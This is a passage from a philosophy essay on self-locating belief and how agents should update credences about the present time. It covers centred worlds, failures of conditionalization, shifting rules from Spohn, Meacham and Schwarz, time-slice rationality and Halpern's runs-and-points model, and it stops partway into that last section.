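# Self-locating belief and the representation of time in decision-theoretic agents

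## What does an agent know when it knows what time it is?

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. "It is now noon" expresses such a belief, whereas "The meeting starts at noon" describes the world and, if true, is as true at eleven as at one. The difference matters for any agent, meaning anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes and wants, whether a person, a player in a game or a computer program. An agent may have a detailed and accurate history of the world and still not know where in that history it is.

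The standard example about time comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). A professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and believes, correctly, that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain the change, because he had held it all along. He gets up because he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. Citing his belief that it starts at noon explains his action only if we assume he also believes that it is noon. If he had thought it was 5 p.m., the explanation would fail. Philosophers call words like "now", "here" and "I" indexicals, since what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Perry called these ones essential because replacing them with other terms ruins the explanation unless a further indexical belief is added.

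David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described a case in which no ordinary fact is missing, whereas the professor might seem to lack one that a clock could have given him. Two gods know every truth about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would gain knowledge without learning any new truth about the world. Lewis also gave a version about time. An insomniac lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 without keeping track of the hours. He knows that he spends that whole night awake and wondering what time it is, but at 3:49 a.m. he does not know that it is 3:49.

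Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) that cases like the two gods have to be strange. Ordinary people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, and learning a plain fact about whoever fits it would end their ignorance. Intuitions about omniscient gods may be a poor basis for a theory. The professor's case is better evidence because it is ordinary. His relevant beliefs about the world are the same before and after he stands up, but his behaviour differs.

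### Worlds with a marked position

A possible world is one complete way for things to be, including its whole history. An ordinary belief divides possible worlds into those that fit it and those that do not. Self-locating beliefs need a finer division, which Lewis based on a suggestion by the philosopher W. V. Quine. In Quine's example, a cat chased by a dog wants to be on a roof. Some possible worlds contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. We cannot say whether the cat hopes for or fears such a world until we pick a position in it and ask about the cat there.

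A centred world is a possible world together with a marked position in it. For questions about time, the position can be a time, so a centred world is a pair (*w*, *t*). The belief that the meeting starts now corresponds to the set of pairs in which the meeting starts at *t* in *w*. The belief that it starts at noon corresponds to the set of all pairs in which the meeting starts at noon in *w*, whatever *t* is. Ordinary beliefs, like this second one, are the special case in which changing *t* never changes whether a pair is in the set.

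The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disputes that the marker carries information. He holds that someone who does not know what time it is does not fully know which world is actual. The insomniac can pick out his present thought as this very thought, and that thought occurs at 3:49 in some worlds and at 2:15 in others. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, objects that this account leaves a gap in decision theory. Suppose two people want to meet, and both know that one of them must turn left and the other right. They share all their beliefs and desires about the world, yet they have to do different things. If we use centred worlds to represent their beliefs, those beliefs differ, and the ordinary principle that choices follow from beliefs, desires and options needs no change.

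### Credence, utility and choice

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization: on learning *E* and nothing more, an agent's new credence in any claim *A* should equal its old credence in *A* given *E*,

P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A* | *E*) = P_old(*A* and *E*) / P_old(*E*).

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The usual advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

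Lewis asked what happens to this apparatus if centred worlds replace worlds, and answered "very little". Probabilities and utilities attach to finer points, and the rest stays the same. His example is another of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or low in the stacks of the Widener library, where the way out is up. He also knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one in each building. Each may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes eight cases. In the world where both go down, the man at Stanford gets out and the other does not, so a utility for that world as a whole would be useless to Lingens. He needs a credence *p* that he is the man at Stanford. If getting out is worth 1 and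 staying lost is worth 0, going down has expected utility *p* and going up has 1 − *p*, so he should go down when *p* exceeds one half.

The same sum applies to times. A professor with credence 0.7 that it is noon and 0.3 that it is 11:30 is weighing two positions in the same day.

So far "very little" looks right. The difficulty arises when beliefs must change over time, as Egan and Titelbaum explain and Lewis acknowledged in a 1996 footnote. At 11:30 the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, and conditionalization can never lower that certainty, even when noon arrives. Lingens's problem doesn't reveal this difficulty because it concerns a single choice at a single moment.

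For an agent that chooses repeatedly, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can distinguish. Moments the agent cannot tell apart form one information set, and a policy has to treat them alike. The insomniac cannot follow the rule "get up at four", because he cannot tell four o'clock from three. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility as judged before anything happens.

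Judging a policy in advance can give a different verdict from judging an act at the time. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

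Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it performs that act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way people choose, an agent who takes only the opaque box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one who takes both should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The choice cannot change a prediction already made, so taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more whatever credence the agent has that the million is there, and causal theory recommends taking both. If the agent can commit itself to a policy before the predictor looks, the commitment affects the prediction, and both theories favour a policy of taking one box. Causal theory's recommendation therefore depends on whether the agent decides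 before or after the prediction.

### Clocks and orders

"Where the decision sits" assumes some ordering of events, which may be total or partial. In a total order, one of any two distinct events comes before the other. A partial order leaves some pairs unordered. Suppose Ann makes tea and then posts a letter, while Ben waters his plants and then reads the letter when it arrives. Ann made the tea before she posted the letter, and she posted it before Ben read it, so the tea came before the reading. But these facts don't settle whether the tea came before the watering. Adding a date and hour to every event can turn the partial order into a total one, though some models of agents don't do this.

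A global time order is a single sequence in which every event has its place, whether or not any agent can observe it. A local clock is something in the agent's own state that changes as time passes for it, such as a step counter, a growing memory, or a feeling of having waited a long while. An agent can have good information about one and very little about the other. A program that adds one to a counter at each step can tell that step 4,000 came after step 3,999, but it cannot tell from the counter alone whether the day is Tuesday, or whether someone switched it off for a month between the two steps. Lewis's insomniac has the opposite problem. He has the calendar and knows the whole course of the night, but his local clock has failed because his state of mind hardly changes from hour to hour.

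### Does action need the belief?

Perry's argument assumed that the professor's "now" belief helps explain why he gets out of his chair. Several philosophers doubt that action requires beliefs of this kind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever made the longest case in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They imagine a god who can close a door just by thinking that it is closed, and who brings about whatever it likes without thinking about itself. They argue that ordinary action doesn't require thoughts about oneself either. For example, they explain why François ducks under a table without using the word "I": he believes that a gunman is about to shoot François, wants François to stay unharmed, and believes that François will escape if François ducks under the table.

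But a bystander, Anais, might share all three of François's attitudes and run for help instead. Cappelen and Dever answer that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to movement only when it matches one of them. François's ducking is in his inventory and not in hers. Ofra Magidor made nearly the same point by observing that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill by lifting Jill's. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) present the inventory as one way action could work. They add a demigod, Semiramis, who can put a beer on the table merely by intending it but cannot do the same with a biscuit on the sideboard. She need not know her limits, because she can intend things at random and let some of the intentions fail. In *Acting Without Me*, they extend the argument to companies, saying that Apple announces a telephone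 without locating anything relative to itself or having a body to keep track of.

The god example probably does show that action as such requires no belief about oneself, but it shows much less about agents with limited powers. Joel Smith, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, reports a reply by Stephan Torre in which Anais has a magical power to make François duck but does not know it. The action is in her inventory, but she will not perform it because she does not believe it is one of her options. Semiramis might discover such a power by intending things at random. An agent for whom failed attempts are harmful cannot rely on that, and has to compare the actions it believes it can perform. Dilip Ninan's simpler objection is that ducking, as opposed to François's ducking, is something both people can do, so a difference in inventories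 does not explain why only one of them does it.

Another objection accepts that the special beliefs exist but denies that they are indexical. Ruth Millikan (1990), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, held that their psychological role sets them apart. On her view, each person has a private inner name for herself, an "active self-name", connected to her abilities so that thoughts containing it can move her body. Millikan's own name, which she writes "@RM", refers to Millikan, but not by a rule that it picks out whoever is thinking it. This is a real alternative account of how the mind refers, but the belief is still needed. Lingens can read any number of facts about "Rudolf Lingens" and remain stuck until he connects them with his active self-name, so the name has the role that Perry gave to "I". Egan and Titelbaum likewise conclude that Millikan's argument removes only the indexicals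 and keeps the self-locating attitudes.

For time, even that substitution seems to fail. Daniel Morgan (2019), in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, thinks it is an open question whether "I" is essential but much clearer that "now" is. A private name can replace "I" because it refers to the same person for life, so the agent can form stable habits of acting on it. A similar name for the present would have to refer to 3 p.m. when used at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. when used at 8 p.m. An expression that refers to whatever time it is used at is an indexical by Millikan's own standard. If each moment instead had its own name, no name would last long enough for the agent to form a settled disposition to act on it, and it would be a mystery how each name comes to refer to its moment. Morgan's explanation for the difference is that an agent exists at many times and has to choose when to act, but is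 only one person and never has to choose whom to act through.

Smith notes a weakness in the argument. Like an earlier one by José Luis Bermúdez about "I", it assumes that an explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have all the attitudes it cites and still not act. But paralysis or weakness of will can stop anyone from acting, whatever they believe. A defender of Cappelen and Dever might also extend the inventory to times and say that leaving at noon becomes available to the professor only at noon, so his standing intention has no effect until then. Yet in Cappelen and Dever's model an agent acts when he notices a match, and something about the professor has to change at noon for him to notice it.

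An agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment. Whatever one thinks about indexicals, if an agent's behaviour depends only on its local state, and it reliably sits still at 11:30 and gets up at noon, it must be in different local states at the two times. An alarm clock meets this condition without believing anything. When the professor is unsure of the hour, he also needs a credence about what time it is now, so that he can weigh the chance that it is already noon against the nuisance of arriving early.

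## How should beliefs about the present change as time passes?

On Thursday evening Maria is certain that today is Thursday. She sleeps, wakes up, and is certain that today is Friday. Her change of mind is sensible, but conditionalization cannot produce it. Whatever evidence *E* she conditionalizes on, her new credence in "today is Thursday" is P_old(Thursday and *E*) / P_old(*E*). She gave no credence to any other day, so the numerator and denominator are equal and her new credence is still 1.

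If *E* rules out Thursday, as seeing Friday's newspaper would, then P_old(*E*) is 0 and the fraction is undefined. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, gives the example of someone watching a clock she knows to be accurate. She gave each new reading credence 0 a moment before, so conditionalization cannot be used to update her credences, even though she has the best possible evidence about the time.

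Richard Jeffrey's more general rule doesn't help. Jeffrey designed it for experiences that make an agent more or less confident of something without making it certain, such as a glimpse of an object by candlelight. The experience gives new credences Q to a set of exclusive alternatives *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ that cover all the possibilities, and every other credence follows as a weighted average:

P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A* | *E*₁) · Q(*E*₁) + … + P_old(*A* | *E*ₙ) · Q(*E*ₙ).

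Jeffrey's rule requires each alternative to have had some credence beforehand, and "today is Friday" had none. Given any alternative that did have some, Maria's old credence in Thursday was 1, so the average is 1 again. In *Sleeping Beauty and shifted Jeffrey conditionalization*, Kim (2009) gives up strict conditionalization for self-locating credences and, as the title indicates, adds a shift to Jeffrey's rule.

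Maria would still update wrongly if she had not been certain that it was Thursday. Suppose that on Thursday evening she has a credence of 0.001 that it is already Friday. In the morning her watch shows Friday, and she conditionalizes on "my watch shows Friday now". The only possibilities that survive are ones she took seriously on Thursday evening, in which her watch showed Friday that evening. She ends up believing that she had misread her watch or mistaken the day, when in fact a night has passed. Conditionalization works by eliminating possibilities, which suits a question whose answer stays fixed, but the answer to "what day is it now?" changes.

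It is also hard to say what she would conditionalize on. Spohn (2017) observes in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* that if he shut his eyes and ears for the day, he would still rationally stop believing that it is Thursday. Miriam Schoenfield suggested in 2016 that an agent who learns something should update on the fact that she has learned it. Darren Bradley replies that this does not solve the problem, because someone who was certain on Sunday that it was Sunday would still be certain of it after updating.

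### Moving the marker

Spohn's replacement rules start from Lewis's centred worlds and add structure to them. Times are whole numbers, and a world is a sequence of momentary states, one for each time. Each possibility (*t*, *w*) therefore represents time twice, since *t* marks "now" and the states in *w* are ordered by time.

This gives two ways of shifting a possibility by *z* units. An indexical shift moves the marker and leaves history unchanged, so (*t*, *w*) becomes (*t* + *z*, *w*). An objective shift keeps the marker where it is and makes everything in the world happen *z* units later. Spohn uses the two shifts to sort claims. He calls "Newman is born on 1 January 2000" an eternal proposition because moving the marker doesn't change it, while an objective shift of three days turns it into the claim that Newman is born on 4 January. "Today is 1 March 2016" changes under an indexical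 shift but not under an objective one. "It will rain tomorrow" changes under either shift alone but not under both together, because the rain and the present then move by the same amount.

An agent who is certain of the time does not need this machinery, because each of her beliefs about the present has an eternal counterpart with the same credence. If she is sure it is Thursday, for example, she is equally confident that "it is raining today" and that "it rains on Thursday". Spohn thinks this is why epistemologists, who usually have clocks around them, could ignore the present for so long. Difficulties arise when the agent's beliefs have to change.

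Suppose, then, that an agent undergoes nothing between two moments except the passing of time, which she notices through an inner sense. Let *d*(*z*) be her credence, at the later moment, that *z* units have passed. Spohn's core rule combines this with what she believed before about the time:

P_new(now = *t*′) = the sum of P_old(now = *t*) · *d*(*z*) over all *t* and *z* with *t* + *z* = *t*′.

In one of his examples, an agent was unsure whether it was 6 or 7 June, and is now unsure whether one or two days have passed. Let her old credences be 0.6 and 0.4, and let *d* be 0.7 for one day and 0.3 for two. Today is 8 June if two days have passed since the 6th, which contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or if one day has passed since the 7th, which contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Her credence in 8 June is therefore 0.46, with 0.42 for the 7th and 0.12 for the 9th. For Maria the sum has a single term,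 1 × 1, so all her credence moves from Thursday to Friday.

Spohn puts almost no constraint on *d*, except that time must not run backwards. A bad sense of time is no more irrational than bad eyesight, though it is a good reason to check a watch. He assumes that uncertainty about the starting date and uncertainty about the elapsed time are independent, but concedes that he can offer little support for this beyond not seeing how they could depend on each other. This assumption leads to difficulties discussed below.

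The core rule covers only beliefs about what time it is. To extend it, Spohn notes that any claim *A* about the present amounts, at each time *t*, to some eternal proposition *A*(*t*). On 8 June "it rained yesterday" amounts to "it rained on 7 June". So the general rule is

P_new(*A*) = the sum of P_old(*A*(*t* + *z*) | now = *t*) · P_old(now = *t*) · *d*(*z*) over all *t* and *z*.

Now let *A* be eternal. Then *A*(*t* + *z*) is *A* for all *t* and *z*. The values of *d* add up to 1 and drop out, leaving the sum of P_old(*A* | now = *t*) · P_old(now = *t*), which is P_old(*A*). Even if Maria is badly confused about how long she slept, that gives her no reason to change her mind about when Newman was born. The shift moves probability only between times within the same world.

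In *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, Bradley (2011) opposes the popular view that we need new norms of belief change for cases where time merely passes. He argues that in an important range of cases, a new temporal belief should have no effect on eternal ones. Spohn's result is consistent with this claim about eternal beliefs. But Maria also has to stop believing that it is Thursday, and she needs some rule for doing that.

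The agent usually also sees and hears things as time passes. Spohn first shifts her beliefs to account for the time she senses has passed, then conditionalizes on what she perceives. In the reverse order, she would learn the time from a clock, and then her unreliable inner sense of time would make her uncertain again. The evidence takes the form "now *E*". For example, she sees that the hands of her watch point to ten now, and infers the hour because she trusts the watch, since nobody perceives the hour directly. Schwarz gave the physical reason in January 2026, which is that photoreceptors have the same output whenever and wherever photons activate them.

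Write *E*(*t*) for the eternal proposition that *E* holds at *t*. Conditionalizing on "now *E*" makes the new credence that now is *t* proportional to

P_old(now = *t*) · P_old(*E*(*t*) | now = *t*).

If an agent looks at a working watch in the morning and it shows ten, the second factor is close to 1 for ten o'clock and close to 0 for every other hour, so nearly all the credence goes to ten. A church clock that the agent knows has stopped at ten shows ten at every hour, so the factor is the same for every *t* and cancels out. Seeing the clock therefore doesn't change the agent's credences about the time, even when the clock is right.

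Unlike the passing of time, evidence about what time it is can change eternal beliefs. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, mentions a passenger on a long flight who isn't sure when the plane will land. Learning that it is already six in the evening lets her rule out every earlier landing time.

### The prisoner and the light

In 2003 Frank Arntzenius invented a case that needs both steps. A dictator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to free a prisoner within a day or hold him for three years. At 6 p.m. the guards lock him in an empty cell with a burning light. If he is to stay in prison, they will turn the light off a minute before midnight; otherwise it will burn all night. The prisoner knows all this and stays awake to watch.

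Spohn works out the case in whole hours, with a light that in fact stays on. By 11 p.m. the prisoner's imprecise sense of time has left his credence spread over five hours, as shown in the second column of the table. The third column gives the probability that the light is on at each hour, which drops to one half from midnight onwards because the coin then determines whether the light is on. The last column is the product of these two, rescaled to add up to 1.

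| Hour | Sense of time alone | Light on, if it is that hour | After he sees the light on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 p.m. | 1/9 | 1 | 2/15 |
| 10 p.m. | 2/9 | 1 | 4/15 |
| 11 p.m. | 3/9 | 1 | 6/15 |
| Midnight | 2/9 | 1/2 | 2/15 |
| 1 a.m. | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1/15 |

His credence that it is still before midnight has risen from 2/3 to 4/5. If it is before midnight, the burning light is no evidence about the coin, and release has probability 1/2. If midnight has passed, the burning light means that he will go free. His credence in release is therefore 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1 = 3/5. If he had a reliable clock, his credence in release would have stayed at 1/2, because at 11 p.m. the light is on however the coin landed.

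Suppose first that at 1 a.m. he has not checked the light since the evening. He thinks that one, two or three more hours have passed since 11 p.m., with credences 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the core rule, his credences for the hours from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. are 1/36, 4/36, 8/36, 10/36, 8/36, 4/36 and 1/36. His credence that it is before midnight is therefore 5/36, and he should expect the light to be on with probability 5/36 + 1/2 × 31/36 = 41/72. The light is on in every history in which he goes free, so when he sees that it is on, his credence in release becomes 1/2 ÷ 41/72 = 36/41, or about 0.88.

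Spohn thinks it more plausible that the prisoner also looked at 11 p.m., and for this version he mistakenly gives the credence in release as 60/70, about 0.86. Once the prisoner has seen the light on at 11 p.m., his beliefs about the hour and about release are no longer independent, because if midnight had already passed, he is certainly going free. Release now has credence 3/5, so if his credence is divided into 60 parts, 36 belong to release and 24 to detention. In the detention parts it was 9, 10 or 11 p.m. when he looked, in the proportions 1, 2 and 3. After one to three more hours, 5 of the 24 parts still lie before midnight. The light is therefore on in 36 + 5 = 41 parts, and his credence in release is 36/41, the same as before. Spohn gets 60/70 by resetting release to 50–50 for every hour from midnight on, which ignores what the prisoner learned from the first look.

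The two answers had to agree because the light never comes back on in this story. Seeing it on at 1 a.m. implies that it was on earlier, so the earlier look adds no information. The error was in the arithmetic, not in Spohn's general rule, which also gives the right number because it uses credences conditional on the hour and so keeps the connection between the hour and the coin.

### Rip wakes up

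Other philosophers have proposed different replacements for conditionalization. A story from a survey by Michael Titelbaum, which Spohn retells, helps compare them. On 4 July Rip has credence 0.7 that it rains today. He falls asleep and wakes up much later, with no idea what day it is. Titelbaum thought that anyone who updates by shifting would have trouble saying which belief should now have credence 0.7. Spohn replies that if Rip knew the date when he fell asleep, he should still give 0.7 to "it rained on 4 July", but he need not give 0.7 to any belief of the form "it rained so many days ago".

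Suppose Rip sleeps for either one day or two, and when he wakes he has credence 1/2 in each. Suppose also that his credence in rain on 5 July was 0.2, and that the weather is independent of how long he sleeps. If today is the 5th, "it rained yesterday" is about the 4th and has probability 0.7. If today is the 6th, it is about the 5th and has probability 0.2. His credence that it rained yesterday should therefore be the average of the two, 0.45.

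Spohn's rule belongs to a family that recentres: each possibility keeps its world and gets a later marker. According to Spohn, Moritz Schulz had proposed the same two steps in 2010. Meacham recentres in a different way. He wants an agent's new credence in *A* to equal her old credence that *A* would be true at her next moment, given that her next evidence would be what it in fact is:

P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A* will be true next | *E* will be the evidence next).

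Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, had already suggested essentially this formula. "Next" means the next point at which new information arrives, however far off that is. The formula now handles the clock-watcher's case, because she was certain that if her next evidence was the later reading, it would then be the later time. Meacham gives another case, in which an agent is sure that Mount St Helens erupts either now or a moment from now and thinks the two equally likely. A moment later, her credence that it *has* erupted goes from 1/2 to 1, though she has learned nothing new about the volcano.

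If Rip expected all along to sleep for one day or two with equal probability, this rule gives 0.45 as well. The two kinds of recentring give different results when the sleeper's expectations disagree with how long the sleep seems to have lasted on waking. Schwarz, in *Belief update*, calls rules like Spohn's "pulling" rules, because the later self works out how far to shift, and calls his own a "pushing" rule. He imagines a patient who is about to enter a medical coma and is 90 per cent confident that it will last a week and 10 per cent confident that it will last a day. The patient's inner sense of time doesn't work in comas. When he wakes, it will give 90 per cent to one day, 5 per cent to two and only 1 per cent to a week, and he knows this in advance. He should therefore ignore the feeling and stay 90 per cent confident of a week.

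Under a pulling rule, he instead shifts his credences and then conditionalizes on having just woken up. His credence in a week-long coma starts at 0.9, and the shift puts only 1 per cent of that, or 0.009, at the moment of waking. His credence in a one-day coma starts at 0.1, and the shift puts 90 per cent of that, or 0.09, at the moment of waking. Conditionalizing then lowers his credence in a week-long coma to 0.009/0.099, which is 1/11.

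The rule would still fail if the patient had a better sense of time. Suppose his feeling on waking matched his expectations exactly, with 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so he would end up almost 99 per cent confident of a week, having counted the same opinion twice. Spohn's assumption of independence fails here because the length of the coma is a fact about the world, and the patient already has views about it. Spohn can avoid the problem by using small worlds that include the weather but not the coma, as he does with the prisoner. This is a significant restriction, since most people who go to sleep have some idea when they will wake.

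Pushing rules have their own difficulty because an agent may have more than one next moment. Meacham considers someone who is about to split into two people with identical evidence. She is certain that each of them will be her successor, so the formula gives credence 1 to "I am the first" and credence 1 to "I am the second". These claims are incompatible, so their credences cannot total more than 1. Meacham fixes this by rescaling the credences, for example separately within each world, but the simple formula does not specify how to rescale them. Erasing someone's memory can create the same kind of doubt about who succeeds whom. This is one reason it is so hard to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman may wake twice without remembering the first time.

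Another family of proposals removes the centre from the evidence before using it. In *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, Schwarz described this as the most popular answer in philosophy. Rip's evidence is "I am waking up now, stiff and hungry". Its uncentred part is that Rip wakes up stiff and hungry at some time. He conditionalizes on that, and then in each remaining world he puts the marker at the one moment when he wakes up in this state. That moment is on the 5th in the one-day worlds and on the 6th in the two-day worlds, so he again gives "it rained yesterday" a credence of 0.45.

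This decentring works only if the evidence is true at just one moment in each world. Suppose the prisoner's evidence is "the light is on now". The uncentred part is that the light is on at some time tonight, which he already knew at six o'clock, so his credence in release would stay at 1/2. The method gives 3/5 again if we describe his evidence more precisely, as "the light is on at the moment when it feels to me like about eleven". That evidence is certain if he is to go free and has probability 6/9 if he is not, so his credence in release becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 6/9) = 3/5. The method therefore depends on his having some experience that occurs only once, and he is unlikely to have one in an empty cell.

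Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, had earlier defended a version that allows for repetition. The agent first sets her credence in each world according to whether her evidence is compatible with any position in it, and then divides that credence among the compatible positions. Suppose she has two worlds with two possible positions each, and credence 1/4 in each position. Her evidence then eliminates one position in the first world. If she deletes that position and rescales, her credence in the first world drops from 1/2 to 1/3. On Meacham's rule, her credence in each world stays at 1/2, because each still has a compatible position. He notes that Joseph Halpern defended a similar account. The rule has a drawback in the prisoner's case. If the prisoner had only the coarse evidence that the light is on now, his credence in release would not change until he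 was sure that midnight had passed.

Stalnaker and Sarah Moss also try to explain updating mainly with ordinary propositions. Milano (2018) discusses both in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*. Moss treats updating as a kind of communication, in which memory passes on an earlier self's beliefs much as a speaker does to a hearer. On this account, Rip wakes with the belief that it probably rained on 4 July, and he has to work out for himself how long ago that was. Stalnaker uses centred worlds to represent a person's state of belief but takes the contents of the beliefs to be uncentred. Milano objects that this separates the state from what the person believes, and prefers to extend conditionalization to centred propositions directly.

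Titelbaum keeps conditionalization unchanged but applies it only to claims whose truth value cannot change in the meantime. A further principle connects models that use different sets of claims. Rip keeps his credence of 0.7 in "it rained on 4 July". The truth value of "it rained yesterday" can change, so he needs a permanent substitute, such as "it rained on the day before Rip woke up". He can use this one because he is certain that he is waking up now. An agent who might be at either of two indistinguishable wakings has no such substitute, but she may have one if we add a trivial mark that tells the wakings apart. A detail that seems irrelevant can therefore change what she should believe under the theory.

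All these rules prescribe the same beliefs for ordinary sleepers, but they differ for agents who split, whose evidence repeats, or whose sense of time conflicts with what they expected. For someone like the coma patient, who has a single future and firm views about it, the pushing rule looks best.

### Does the earlier belief matter at all?

Theoretical arguments also support the pushing rule. In *Changing minds in a changing world*, Schwarz showed that well-known arguments for conditionalization lead to this combination of shifting and conditionalizing once centred information comes in. Schwarz's 2025 blog post *Dynamic rationality* lists two results that hold under the usual idealizations. Following the rule uniquely maximizes the expected accuracy of one's beliefs, and an agent is safe from Dutch books over time if and only if she follows it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look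 fair when offered but together guarantee a loss.

He also says that he and Meacham probably haven't convinced anyone. He thinks this is because most philosophers don't believe in rules of this type at all. *Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs* lists rejecting such rules among the main responses to the failure of conditionalization, along with uncentred contents and new updating rules. On this view, rational credences depend only on present evidence, and earlier beliefs matter only to the extent that the agent now has evidence of them. Maria's case is then no longer a puzzle, because her evidence on Friday supports "today is Friday" and nobody has to explain how she moved from her Thursday beliefs to this one.

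But something must still determine how strongly present evidence supports each claim, usually a fixed set of prior credences over centred worlds, or positions within possible worlds. Meacham pointed out in 2008 that this allows unwanted changes in belief. Suppose someone watching a clock at 9:00 has credence 1/2 that she is in world A and 1/2 that she is in world B. At 9:01, her two possible positions are A at 9:01 and B at 9:01. If she simply conditionalizes her priors over positions, these two need not have equal priors, even though the 9:00 positions did. Her credences about which world is actual could therefore swing wildly from minute to minute. Meacham's own rule prevents this by setting credences in worlds first, but it still needs a further principle of continuity to divide credence among positions within a world.

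The debate has moved to this more general question in recent years. Brian Hedden and others defend time-slice rationality, the view that whether someone is rational at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Builes (2020) argued in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that anyone who accepts this view should also accept a particular account of self-locating belief. The main reply is Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025). In one of his examples, you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You can work out that one apple is left only if your belief about the two apples lasts long enough for you to subtract from it.

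A defender of time slices will say that your memory of the two apples is part of your present evidence, so Schwarz tries a case where the present evidence is neutral. A woman sets up a machine on Monday that will make an exact copy of her kitchen with her in it. By Saturday the copy exists, with the same experiences and apparent memories as the original. If she relies only on her present evidence, and that evidence is the same for both, she should be about 50 per cent confident that she is the copy, and so that she never went to school. Suppose that on Monday she paid $0.90 for a bet that pays $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday she will be willing to sell it back for $0.60, a loss of $0.30 that she could have predicted on Monday. Schwarz says that she should stay confident that she is the original, because nothing she learned during the week was a reason to doubt it by the standards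 she held on Monday.

One could answer the kitchen case by saying that only the original has genuine memories, and that these are better evidence than false ones, but this answer fails in another of Schwarz's cases. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. Someone opens the red chest in front of you on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, that night you will be put into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. Suppose only genuine memories count on Wednesday. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories of empty chests are genuine and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red chest, only the memory of the empty green chest is genuine, so your credence in blue should be 1/2. The same holds for the green chest, with the colours reversed. So you know on Sunday that your credence in blue should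 rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, which can't be right.

Schwarz's own answer also has a drawback. An ideal agent would retain what it saw on Monday, but nobody can build such an agent if memory erasure prevents Monday's observations from affecting Wednesday's beliefs. For an agent whose memory is erased in this way, he recommends keeping a credence of 1/3 for each chest and updating as though it had learned nothing. He also accepts that creatures with limited memories may do well to forget things they are unlikely to need. The pushing rule doesn't allow for such forgetting, because it can only be applied if the agent still has its old credences.

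## What changes when an agent has no reliable access to the time?

Forgetting and losing track of time are easy to confuse, because the same sleep or drug often causes both. To distinguish them, we need a model in which an agent can have either a memory or a clock without the other. Computer scientists developed one for networks of machines, which often don't share a clock. The standard account is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004), Halpern applied the model to puzzles about self-locating belief.

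### Runs, points and information sets

At each moment, every agent is in a local state. A poker player's local state might include her cards, the bets so far and her knowledge that Alice likes to bluff. The environment's state includes everything else that matters, such as the order of the cards left in the deck, or a message that one machine has sent and another has not yet received. For *n* agents, the global state is (*s*ₑ, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), where *s*ₑ is the environment's state and the others are the agents' local states.

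A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is a set of runs. A point (*r*, *m*) is the run *r* together with the time *m*, and is much like a centred world. An agent cannot tell two points apart, written (*r*, *m*) ~ (*r*′, *m*′), if its local state is the same at both. The points it cannot tell apart from (*r*, *m*) make up its information set there, and it knows whatever is true at all of them.

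Suppose Alice tosses two coins, one after the other, and sees both. Bob learns how the first coin landed only after the second toss, and he never learns how the second one landed. If Bob's local state stays empty until he learns how a coin landed, his state after the first toss is the same as his state before it, so at time 1 he cannot know that a coin has been tossed. For Bob to notice that time has passed, his state has to change, so Halpern puts a "tick" in it at time 1. At time 2 the state becomes "tick, heads" or "tick, tails". The tick serves only as a local clock and carries no information about how either coin landed.

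### A clock and a memory

A system is synchronous for an agent if (*r*, *m*) ~ (*r*′, *m*′) always implies *m* = *m*′. Then every point the agent considers possible has the same time, so the agent knows what time it is.

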